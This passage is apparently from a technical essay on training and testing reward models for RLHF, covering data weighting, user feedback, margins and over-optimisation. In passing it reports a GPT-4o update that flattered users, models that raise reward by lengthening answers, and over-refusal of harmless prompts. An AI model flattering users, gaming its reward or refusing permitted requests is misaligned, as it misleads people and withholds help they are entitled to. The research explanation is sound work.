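How much of this applies to reward models depends mainly on how long they train. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their influence. Developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes, and OpenAI's reward model overfitted after one. Weights can make a large difference this early in training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows this with handwritten digits, using 100 examples each of two common digits and 10 each of two rare ones. Without weights, the network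 could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but did not begin to distinguish the rare ones until step 183. With weights, it had learned all four about equally well by step 70.

The closest evidence from RLHF is about weighting by response rather than by situation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining a reward model as the language model changes, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the new language model is likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarization and chat. NVIDIA's gain from weighting comparisons by strength of preference is further evidence that weighting can work. Frequency weights therefore probably work in a reward model trained for one or two passes over the data, but a developer should check by comparing the model's accuracy in each situation with and without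 them.

With DPO, the developer's weights are not the only ones. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, point out that the method already multiplies each comparison's influence by

λ = σ( β log[π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] − β log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] )

At the start of training, π and π_ref are the same model, so λ is 0.5 for every comparison. λ then falls for comparisons the model has learned. Pan and colleagues trained a model once, then trained the original model again with the first result as π_ref. This raised scores on two benchmarks by about 2.5 points on average. Their method gives more weight to comparisons that are easy to learn. If comparisons from rare situations are harder to learn, the method could partly cancel any extra weight a developer had given them.

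### Feedback from users

People who use a chatbot can also supply comparisons or ratings, and their prompts reflect current use. But a situation's share of the feedback depends on its share of use multiplied by how often people respond. If coding makes up 10% of conversations and users give feedback on 3% of them, while casual chat makes up 50% and users give feedback on 0.2%, coding produces three times as much feedback from a fifth as many conversations.

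ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. They know what they meant by their own prompt, which a hired rater has to guess, but they have no reason to choose carefully, and the developer cannot slip in questions with known answers. *Users as Annotators* proposes taking the two responses from models of different strength. If people who pay attention choose the stronger model's response a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, chooses it with probability

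1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, and someone clicking at random chooses it 50% of the time. The developer can estimate each person's η from their past choices and keep only the attentive users. This requires many clicks per person, since a random clicker has about a 6% chance of picking the stronger model at least 14 times in 20. The estimate also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Users whose prompts both models handle equally well will look careless, and removing them would remove their kind of prompt from the data.

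Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have a more serious bias, because whether users click depends on the answer. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where 34% of feedback was positive but the estimated true satisfaction rate was 83%. For example, if 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click, then every 1,000 users give 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so only 29% of the feedback is positive.

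Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic and weight each topic's ratings by its share of all conversations. This importance weighting corrects for people clicking more often on some topics, but not for unhappy users clicking more often within a topic. The same 8 and 20 clicks would result if only half the users were satisfied and 1.6% of them clicked, along with 4% of the others. To distinguish such cases, the method needs a prior estimate of how click rates depend on satisfaction. In simulations with a roughly correct estimate, it was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average. Without an estimate, every version was off by at least 22 points. Morandi and Viswanathan say that developers can get the necessary figures from the feedback itself. Since identical clicks can come from very different levels of satisfaction, asking a random sample of users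 would be safer.

Training on biased clicks can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI found this when it added a reward based on such clicks to the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered users. Meta tried to predict several user reactions, including emoji and whether people continued the conversation, but found the data still noisy after extensive filtering. It relied mainly on trained raters and used only two of the predictors, one for thumbs up and one for whether people continued the conversation, to help select example responses for fine-tuning.

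Users also give feedback in words, such as telling the model that it misread the question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on such remarks improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the tests partly explain this result. In their experiments, models that saw the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges frequently preferred the response that had not fixed it. AI-graded benchmarks may therefore understate how useful the remarks are, at least for correcting specific mistakes.

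### When frequency is a poor guide

Weights based on past use go out of date. Meta's September 2024 reward model predicted raters' choices 72.5% of the time on that month's batch of existing conversations, but only 57% of the time on October's and 56% on November's. Each time Meta added the new batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose above 72%. The chatbot had also changed, so the drop reflects new responses as well as new prompts. Importance weights could not have fixed this, since they only rescale comparisons the developer already has. Newer prompts also helped in reinforcement learning. In a live test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's users scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much people used the chatbot than one trained on older prompts, though more use does not necessarily mean better answers.

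Rare situations can have very little effect on the average loss. If a situation makes up 1% of the data, improving the model's predictions for it from 50/50 guesses to perfect lowers the average loss by only 0.007. The model may still learn something about it from more common situations. InstructGPT's training data were more than 96% English, yet it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. But this transfer can fail. On a difficult test set, Meta's chatbots answered 75% of Hindi messages in English, and Meta's reward model was biased towards the English replies. Meta cut the share of English replies to 1.5% by collecting extra preference pairs and adding training examples based on real failures.

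The reward model may have little left to learn from common situations. A comparison's effect on the model is proportional to w × (1 − σ(z)), where w is the comparison's weight and z is the chosen response's lead. At a lead of 3, the effect is about a tenth of what it is at 0, so the model mostly stops learning from easy comparisons even though the developer keeps paying for them. Meta therefore looks for difficult prompts for reinforcement learning. Picking those with the lowest average reward proved unreliable, because scores from different prompts are not comparable and often reflected length or the number of turns. Nie and colleagues also look at how much the scores of several responses to the same prompt vary, because reinforcement learning has no response to favour if they all score alike. Prompts selected this way no longer match how often situations occur in use, so a developer who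 wants both difficult and representative prompts has to decide how many of each to include.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's 2022 paper is still unusually detailed about these choices. It gives the share of each type of request, the cap per user, the rule for duplicates and the formula for rankings. OpenAI did not weight by type of request. Meta gives its limits on popular characters and opening turns, but not its target shares for languages, regions or users' goals, nor the share of prompts left after removing near-copies. Nie and colleagues say only that Meta "carefully tuned" the mixture of data sources. Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that technical reports for leading models stressed the quality of preference data but gave little or no detail about it. When a model handles a type of request badly, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the developer had few examples of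 it or had many and gave them little weight.

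## Weighting comparisons by how much is at stake

A situation that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the influence, whether a bad answer wastes a minute or puts someone in hospital. To account for consequences, a developer can weight each situation by its frequency times its impact, where impact is the harm that one bad answer does. The reason for multiplying the two comes from expected loss. If situation s has a share p_s of use, the model answers badly in a fraction e_s of those cases, and each bad answer does harm h_s, then

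Expected harm per response = Σ p_s × h_s × e_s

Each unit of reduction in a situation's error rate is worth p_s × h_s, where p_s is the share of questions that fall in that situation and h_s is the harm done by a wrong answer there. If 1% of questions are about doses of medicine and a wrong answer to one does 99 times as much harm as a wrong answer to a routine question, the products 0.01 × 99 and 0.99 × 1 are equal, so each kind of question should get half the total weight.

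For training, the average loss L_s replaces the error rate, and each comparison from situation s gets the weight p_s h_s / q_s, where q_s is the situation's share of the data. If the developer collected comparisons in proportion to use, p_s / q_s is 1 and the weight is the impact, h_s. Multiplying this weight by frequency would count frequency twice.

Safety engineers have long measured risk as severity times likelihood. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend the same for tests of AI models. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful content. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common, so the estimated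 rate of answered requests was about six times as high (7 in 100,000 queries, against 1 in 100,000 for self-harm). Self-harm would still be the greater risk if answering a request about it did more than about six times as much harm as answering a hateful one. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also assesses the risks of AI systems by combining how often groups of people are harmed with a ranking of severity.

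No published scheme appears to weight the comparisons that train a reward model by frequency times impact. A developer may do so privately, since few disclose how they weight comparisons.

### A hundred comparisons with half the weight

Take 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 are high-stakes. For the 100 to carry half the total weight, each has to count 99 times as much as a routine one. That cuts the effective sample size to about 400. Smaller weights cost much less precision:

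| Weight of a high-stakes comparison (routine = 1) | High-stakes share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 6,000 |
| 30 | 23% | 1,700 |
| 99 | 50% | 400 |

Large weights also magnify mistakes. At a weight of 99, one wrong high-stakes label counts as much as 99 wrong routine labels. The imbalance can be even larger against correct labels, because comparisons that the reward model already ranks correctly have little effect on its training. If the model scores the better response 3 points higher, a wrong label has about 20 times the effect of a correct one. A single wrong high-stakes label then has as much effect as about 2,000 correctly labelled routine comparisons with the same score difference.

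Having several raters label the same comparison therefore helps most when the stakes are high. If single raters are right 82% of the time, as estimated earlier for OpenAI's, about 18 of the 100 high-stakes labels will be wrong. With three raters who make independent mistakes, about 9 of the majority labels will be wrong. The 200 extra ratings thus remove about nine errors, which weigh as much as roughly 900 routine ones. Removing roughly 900 errors from the routine comparisons in the same way would take 19,800 extra ratings, two for each comparison.

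Finding new high-stakes prompts can be better still. If they cost nothing to find, the same 200 ratings would buy 200 more comparisons. By the rough measure N(2p − 1)², 300 comparisons with one rater each are worth 123, against 69 for 100 comparisons with three raters each. Each of the 300 would need a weight of only 33, and the effective sample size would rise to about 1,200. But real examples of rare dangers are often hard to find, and then extra raters may be the only option. Those raters also have to know the subject, because three people who don't know the correct dose can easily agree on the wrong one.

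### Strength, certainty and harm

Impact is easily confused with the strength of a preference or the certainty of a label. A rater may find one joke far funnier than another, which is a strong preference with little at stake. Every rater may agree that one email is very slightly better than another, which makes the label certain but the preference weak. A comparison can also have high impact when its label is uncertain, as when raters are split over two answers about a dose of medicine and one answer could kill.

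The loss can treat these quantities separately:

Loss = −Σ w_i log σ( (z_i − m_i) / u_i )

The weight w_i represents the harm at stake. The margin m_i represents the strength of the preference, and a larger value makes the reward model separate the two scores further. The scale u_i represents uncertainty, and a larger value makes the loss less sensitive to the gap between the scores. Setting w_i and u_i to 1 and m_i to 0 gives the ordinary loss.

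Meta used margins in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Raters marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for these grades, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a margin of 1, the loss when the preferred response scores 1 point higher is the same as for a tie without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap. The table shows how often each reward model predicted raters' choices on helpfulness.

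| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains are small and come mostly from pairs with a clear winner. Large margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Touvron and colleagues warn can affect reinforcement learning. As Meta's chatbot improved, raters marked more and more pairs as negligibly different, so large margins applied to fewer pairs, which could happen even if the stakes of the prompts stayed the same.

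Graded preferences can also reduce the size of a reward model's mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained one model on the grades in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data and another with the ordinary loss. On a standard benchmark, the model trained on grades ordered 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for the other model, and its average score gap on those pairs was 0.5, compared with 3.8. The two models' scores may be on different scales, so some of the difference in the gap may reflect a narrower range of scores.

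*ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by strength of preference instead of giving each one a number. It ranks them within groups where the order is likely to be meaningful, such as one rater's answers, and trains the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the comparison ranks higher. On MultiPref, the researchers tried three signals of strength. Ranking by how much the four raters agreed raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Ranking by the strength that raters stated added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Ranking by how quickly raters answered did poorly, perhaps because they also had to answer several other questions about each pair.

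Agreement between raters, the most successful signal, measures how certain a preference is at least as much as how strong it is. It is also expensive to collect. A developer that collected four ratings per comparison instead of one, just to measure agreement, would need 2.8 times as many ratings even with 30% fewer comparisons.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) separate the strength of a preference from uncertainty. They set the margin from the rater's stated strength and learn a scale u for each prompt, limited to between 0.5 and 2. Most prompts have only one comparison, which is too little to estimate u directly. So they train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and check how far each model's preferences on the remaining fifth fall short of or exceed the margins. A small network learns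 to predict u from features of the prompt, and they train the final model with the predicted values.

Their best version also adjusts for the length of responses. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it beat ordinary DPO on 68.0% of 400 test prompts and 65.3% of another 800. With u fixed at 1, the figures were 62.0% and 56.6%, so the learned scale seems to help. But a reward model judged the responses, and each result comes from a single training run. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that u may reflect the difficulty of the task or errors by the auxiliary models, not just uncertainty among raters.

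Other methods use certainty to set the weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses conditions under which clean comparisons keep their full weight of 1. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had an AI model score responses on ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy. Rules with more evenly spread scores were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation as strong as −0.96 on one dataset. Giving these rules less weight worked better on safety benchmarks than weighting all ten equally.

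Weighting by reliability can conflict with weighting by potential harm. If annotators disagree on a comparison about a dangerous drug, it would get a low weight because its label is unreliable and a high weight because a wrong answer could hurt someone. Multiplying the two might produce an ordinary weight, which would hide both problems. It would be better to pay an expert to decide the label.

### Alternatives to a single weight

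A developer can oversample rare situations instead of raising their weight. This avoids occasional huge updates, but showing a comparison 99 times also repeats any mistake in its label 99 times. Changing the mix of real data is safer. Meta trained a separate reward model for safety on about 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness data especially improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

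With separate reward models, raters also don't have to put safety and helpfulness on one scale. Meta's raters judged the two under different instructions, and each reward model was best at predicting its own kind of judgment. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if a prompt had been tagged as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A very helpful answer therefore couldn't make up for a very low safety score. On test data, 89% of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of unsafe responses. The tags on risky prompts were meant to be a second safeguard.

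Meta also trained the safety reward model to classify individual responses as safe or unsafe. This raised its average accuracy on comparisons only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but that figure understates the benefit. The share of unsafe responses it detected, at a cut-off of 0.5, rose from 73% to 90%.

OpenAI combined the two scores differently for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for safety-related prompts that multiplies helpfulness by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with a severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. An answer with a milder violation can still be rewarded. If it scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, its reward is 0.5, more than that of a perfectly safe refusal that scores 0.4 for helpfulness. In a controlled comparison, a model trained this way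 gave safer answers than a model trained to refuse when requests had both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers when requests were clearly malicious. Its remaining violations were also less severe.

A developer can also set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. This requires a cost model, which scores harmfulness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains one alongside a helpfulness model, using an objective from an earlier method called Safe RLHF. A common way to enforce the limit is to maximise

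reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and raise λ whenever the average cost is too high. The developer no longer has to choose a price for harm, because training finds the λ that meets the limit. But someone still has to choose the limit, and a limit on the average allows one catastrophic answer if enough others are harmless.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training can also neglect people whose preferences are in the minority. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that as DPO training went on, the model increasingly favoured the majority's responses, while its preference for the minority's responses started negative and got worse. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

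minimise over models: max over groups g of L_g

Suppose the loss is 0.3 for a majority group and 0.9 for a minority group. A change that moves these losses to 0.5 and 0.6 counts as an improvement, even if it raises the average loss across all comparisons. The groups can be sets of people or kinds of task.

Their algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a comparison from the data and calculate its loss.
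2. Raise the weight of its group by an amount that grows with this loss, correcting for the size of the group, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Update the model on that comparison, using the group's new weight.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter language model. The country with the worst results had a lower loss and higher accuracy than under the equivalent ordinary method, and the gaps between countries narrowed. In simulations, their method also did better than weighting groups by the inverse of their size, especially when the groups differed in more than size. It offered little advantage when groups were balanced and equally hard to learn.

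A group can have high loss without facing high harm. If the raters in a group are split evenly on every comparison, no model can bring that group's loss below 0.69, and the algorithm may keep adding weight to the group even though the model can learn nothing more from it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances worst-group and average performance.

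### How impact weights fail

Impact scores are often little more than guesses. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. Its developers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, which doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness, weights fields of use rather than individual errors, and gives severe fields three times the weight of mild ones. If 1% of the comparisons in a dataset were severe and the rest mild, the severe ones would get 20% of the weight at a ratio of 24, and 3% at a ratio of 3.

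Harms are easier to rank by severity than to measure. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) had AI models list types of violation in order of severity and write stricter and more lenient versions of the same safety rule. They kept a pair of rules only if an AI classifier's verdicts confirmed the order. They then trained the reward model to give a response a lower safety score under the stricter rule. In a check of 100 pairs, people agreed with the intended order 85% of the time. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one violation is than another, which is the information needed to set a weight.

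Heavy weights on harm can also make a model refuse too much. If a harmful answer is weighted 99 times as heavily as an unnecessary refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance of misuse is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 people it refuses have a legitimate reason to ask. Meta saw a similar effect as it added safety data. Its model became overcautious about harmless prompts that contained sensitive words, including one about a dessert called "sex in a pan". Impact scores should include the harm of withholding an answer, which can be serious when someone asks about an overdose.

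Jiang and colleagues found that poorly calibrated safety rewards could push reinforcement learning towards refusals. For a language-learning app, a model trained with a general-purpose AI model as the safety judge scored 0.93 for safety and 3.0 for helpfulness. Training with their own reward model instead gave scores of 0.83 and 4.7. They count this as an improvement because their combined score rose, but a developer who gives safety more weight could reasonably disagree.

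Large weights also make training less stable. In a batch of 64 comparisons with one high-stakes example, a weight of 99 gives that example 61% of the batch's influence. Slightly more than half of batches this size would contain no high-stakes examples, so updates would shift abruptly between the two kinds of data. Larger batches or lower weights reduce the problem.

Even with accurate measurements, people will disagree about the weights. Doctors can estimate how many people a wrong dose would injure, but their training doesn't help them decide how many insults are as bad as one injury. *SHARP* (2026) measures several kinds of harm separately before weighting them, so different groups can apply their own weights to the same measurements. This makes the disagreement visible, but a developer who trains one model for everyone still has to choose one set of weights. By Coyne's distinction, that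 choice calls for raters or representatives with authority as well as expertise.

### The case for equal weights

Equal weights make full use of the data, need no impact scores, and limit the damage from any single wrong label. Their downside may be smaller than it seems, because a model that can learn both the dosing questions and the routine ones doesn't have to get worse at one to improve at the other. Nobody appears to have published a test of frequency-times-impact weights in preference training, so those weights have known drawbacks and no measured benefit.

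Still, equal weighting means that a wrong dose and a dull poem count as equally serious. Equal weighting is easier to defend if the developer also collects more high-stakes comparisons, has experts label them and uses a separate safety score that helpfulness cannot outweigh. If unequal weights are still needed, a ratio of about 10, which makes each high-stakes comparison count ten times as much as an ordinary one, is a more cautious start than 99. In the example above, it keeps about 60% of the effective sample size.

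## Testing the reward model before training on it

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every response without a person checking the result, so its mistakes can affect the whole training run. Developers usually test it first on comparisons they kept out of its training data. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the reward model scores the rater's choice higher, and random guessing would average 50%.

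### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a perfect reward model can't reach 100% agreement with human raters, because raters disagree with each other. If 70% of people prefer response A, a model that correctly scores A higher will match a randomly chosen rater only 70% of the time.

The rate at which raters agree sets a range for the best possible score. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons. If raters split in the same proportion on every comparison, that split must be about 84 to 16, and the best possible score is 84%. If they are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible score is only 73%. A reward model that scores 72% could therefore be 1 point below the maximum or 12 points below it. To find out which, a developer needs several ratings of each test comparison.

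*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulated noisy raters by drawing labels at random from the preferences implied by a large reward model's scores. Of these labels, 33.6% contradicted the scores, so even that model would be only 66.4% accurate on them.

Labeling each comparison by majority vote raises the accuracy ceiling. In the first example, using five raters raises it from 70% to 84%. Accuracy figures are therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of raters per comparison.

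### What goes into the test set

Accuracy also depends on how many of the pairs are easy. If 80% of a test's pairs had a significantly better response and 20% a negligibly better one, Meta's Llama 2 reward model without margins would score 74%. With the proportions reversed, it would score 59%. Removing contested pairs from the test therefore raises the score without changing the model.

Public benchmarks differ just as much. One 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 94% on RewardBench, which includes pairs such as correct and buggy code, but 71% on a set of ordinary human preferences. That set comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used for training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to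 over 90% did not consistently improve results on seven newer tests.

The developer should put all the comparisons for a prompt, and for any near-copies of it, in either the training set or the test set. If the developer splits the comparisons from one ranking at random, the reward model may train on "A beats B" and "B beats C" and then be tested on A against C, which it can get right from memory. The developer should also test on raters who are not in the training data, because a reward model can learn the habits of particular people. When OpenAI tested this for InstructGPT, its reward models predicted the choices of raters from the training data 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6%.

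### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model's quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better language model. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of labels flipped at random. Each served in turn as the "gold" model, which stood in for true human preferences, with the other nine as imperfect copies, for a total of 90 pairings.

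For each pairing, they optimised one language model against the imperfect reward model and a second language model against the gold one, then divided the first language model's gain in gold score by the second's. They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

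These correlations probably make accuracy look like a better predictor than it is, because the ten reward models differed only in the amount of random label noise, whereas real ones also differ in their starting model and their biases.

Changing the test set sometimes made accuracy a better predictor of results. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the reward model had to distinguish very good responses from middling ones. For best-of-n, distinguishing middling responses from poor ones was more informative. Using responses from the language model that would later be trained did not consistently improve the prediction, and replacing test prompts with rewritten ones weakened the prediction for PPO.

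Wen and colleagues also asked whether a test with a fixed budget should use more prompts or more responses per prompt. If the budget is a number of responses, more per prompt is generally better, although the advantage shrinks as the test grows. This is partly because more responses per prompt yield more pairs to compare. A thousand responses make 500 pairs at two per prompt and 2,000 at five. But ranking the extra responses takes more human work. When the researchers instead fixed the number of human comparisons and simulated rating errors, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO. Because PPO is the case that resembles RLHF, this result only weakly supports collecting long rankings.

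### Later evidence

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished prompts from real users. They checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models, because a benchmark that reuses those tests' prompts could seem to predict their results better than it does. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

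Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. It correlated much more weakly with results from PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, and those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse, because they had been built from a different model family than the language model or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF, and they advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

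*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker link. The researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, and measured quality with another reward model. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

One explanation is that some ranking errors do no harm. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the language model's current average. If a bad response wrongly outscores a better one but both score below that average, training will generally discourage the bad one anyway.

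Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose the best response deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the language model produces them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. The average score is −0.44. In a simplified model of training, the push towards a response is its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.014 for the best response and 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training therefore moves towards the mediocre response first and can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would avoid this delay.

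Shang and colleagues designed an accuracy measure that ignores errors in which every rejected response scores below the average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

A perfectly accurate reward model can also be a poor one to train with. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a reward model ranks responses correctly but gives them almost the same score, the low variance leaves hardly any signal for training. The minimum time to reach a given improvement provably grows with the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandth of the variance makes the minimum ten times as long. The variance depends on which responses the language model tends to produce, so a reward model may separate one model's responses well and another's barely at all. This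 may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results when they mixed model families, though they did not test it.

### Over-optimisation

As training pushes the reward model's score up, the true quality of the responses first rises and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

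The simplest cause is noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring responses will tend to have errors that raise their scores. If quality and error are both normally distributed and vary equally, the reward model is 75% accurate and only half of any gain in its score is real. If the error is small enough for 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain is real. This noise makes progress slower than it looks but never makes quality fall. Quality can fall only if the reward model is systematically wrong about unusual responses, for example by giving ever higher scores to ever longer answers. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in reward models of similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that held-out accuracy can't rule out the second, because the preference data may contain few of the responses that training favours.

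*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured how the quality of a language model's outputs rises and then falls as the model is optimised against a reward model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against them, and tracked the large reward model's score for the outputs. They fitted this score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants in the fit, α and β, depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

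| Method | True score at distance d | Distance at the peak | Distance at which all gains are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | 2 times the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | 2.7 times the peak distance |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. It would return to its starting level at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n quality using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

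Larger reward models and more data both improved results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not. The penalty on drift had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the quality attainable for a given amount of drift, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

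*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using an AI judge's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Their formula closely fitted the peak gains, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. By this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds slightly less quality than going from 3,000 to 30,000. Their theory also implies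 that ten times as much data justifies raising the allowed KL divergence by about 2.3. They have not yet tested the rule with human raters or full reinforcement learning.

Recent reward models still have the problem. In *R-Align* (2026), two AI judges with similar benchmark scores each provided the rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making responses longer, while response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

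### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match raters' choices. Among comparisons where its scores imply a 70% chance that raters prefer A, raters should pick A about 70% of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because doubling every score leaves the rankings, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged but turns a 70% prediction into 84%.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is true for best-of-n, which uses only the top response. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. With β at 0.5, doubling the gap between two responses from 1 to 2 makes the ideal model about 55 times as likely to produce the better response as the worse one, up from about 7 times.

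Calibration predicts training results poorly. Wen and colleagues found that a standard measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results. Calibration is more useful for checking whether the reward model accurately represents human disagreement.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) use "calibration" in a different sense in *InfAlign*. They replace each response's score with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response that beats 90% of them gets 0.9, whatever the prompt. They report that this reduced the exploitation of reward model errors. One likely reason is that no response can score above 1, so a response with an extremely high raw score gets no more than one that narrowly beats the best of the starting model's responses.

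### Rewording that flips the choice

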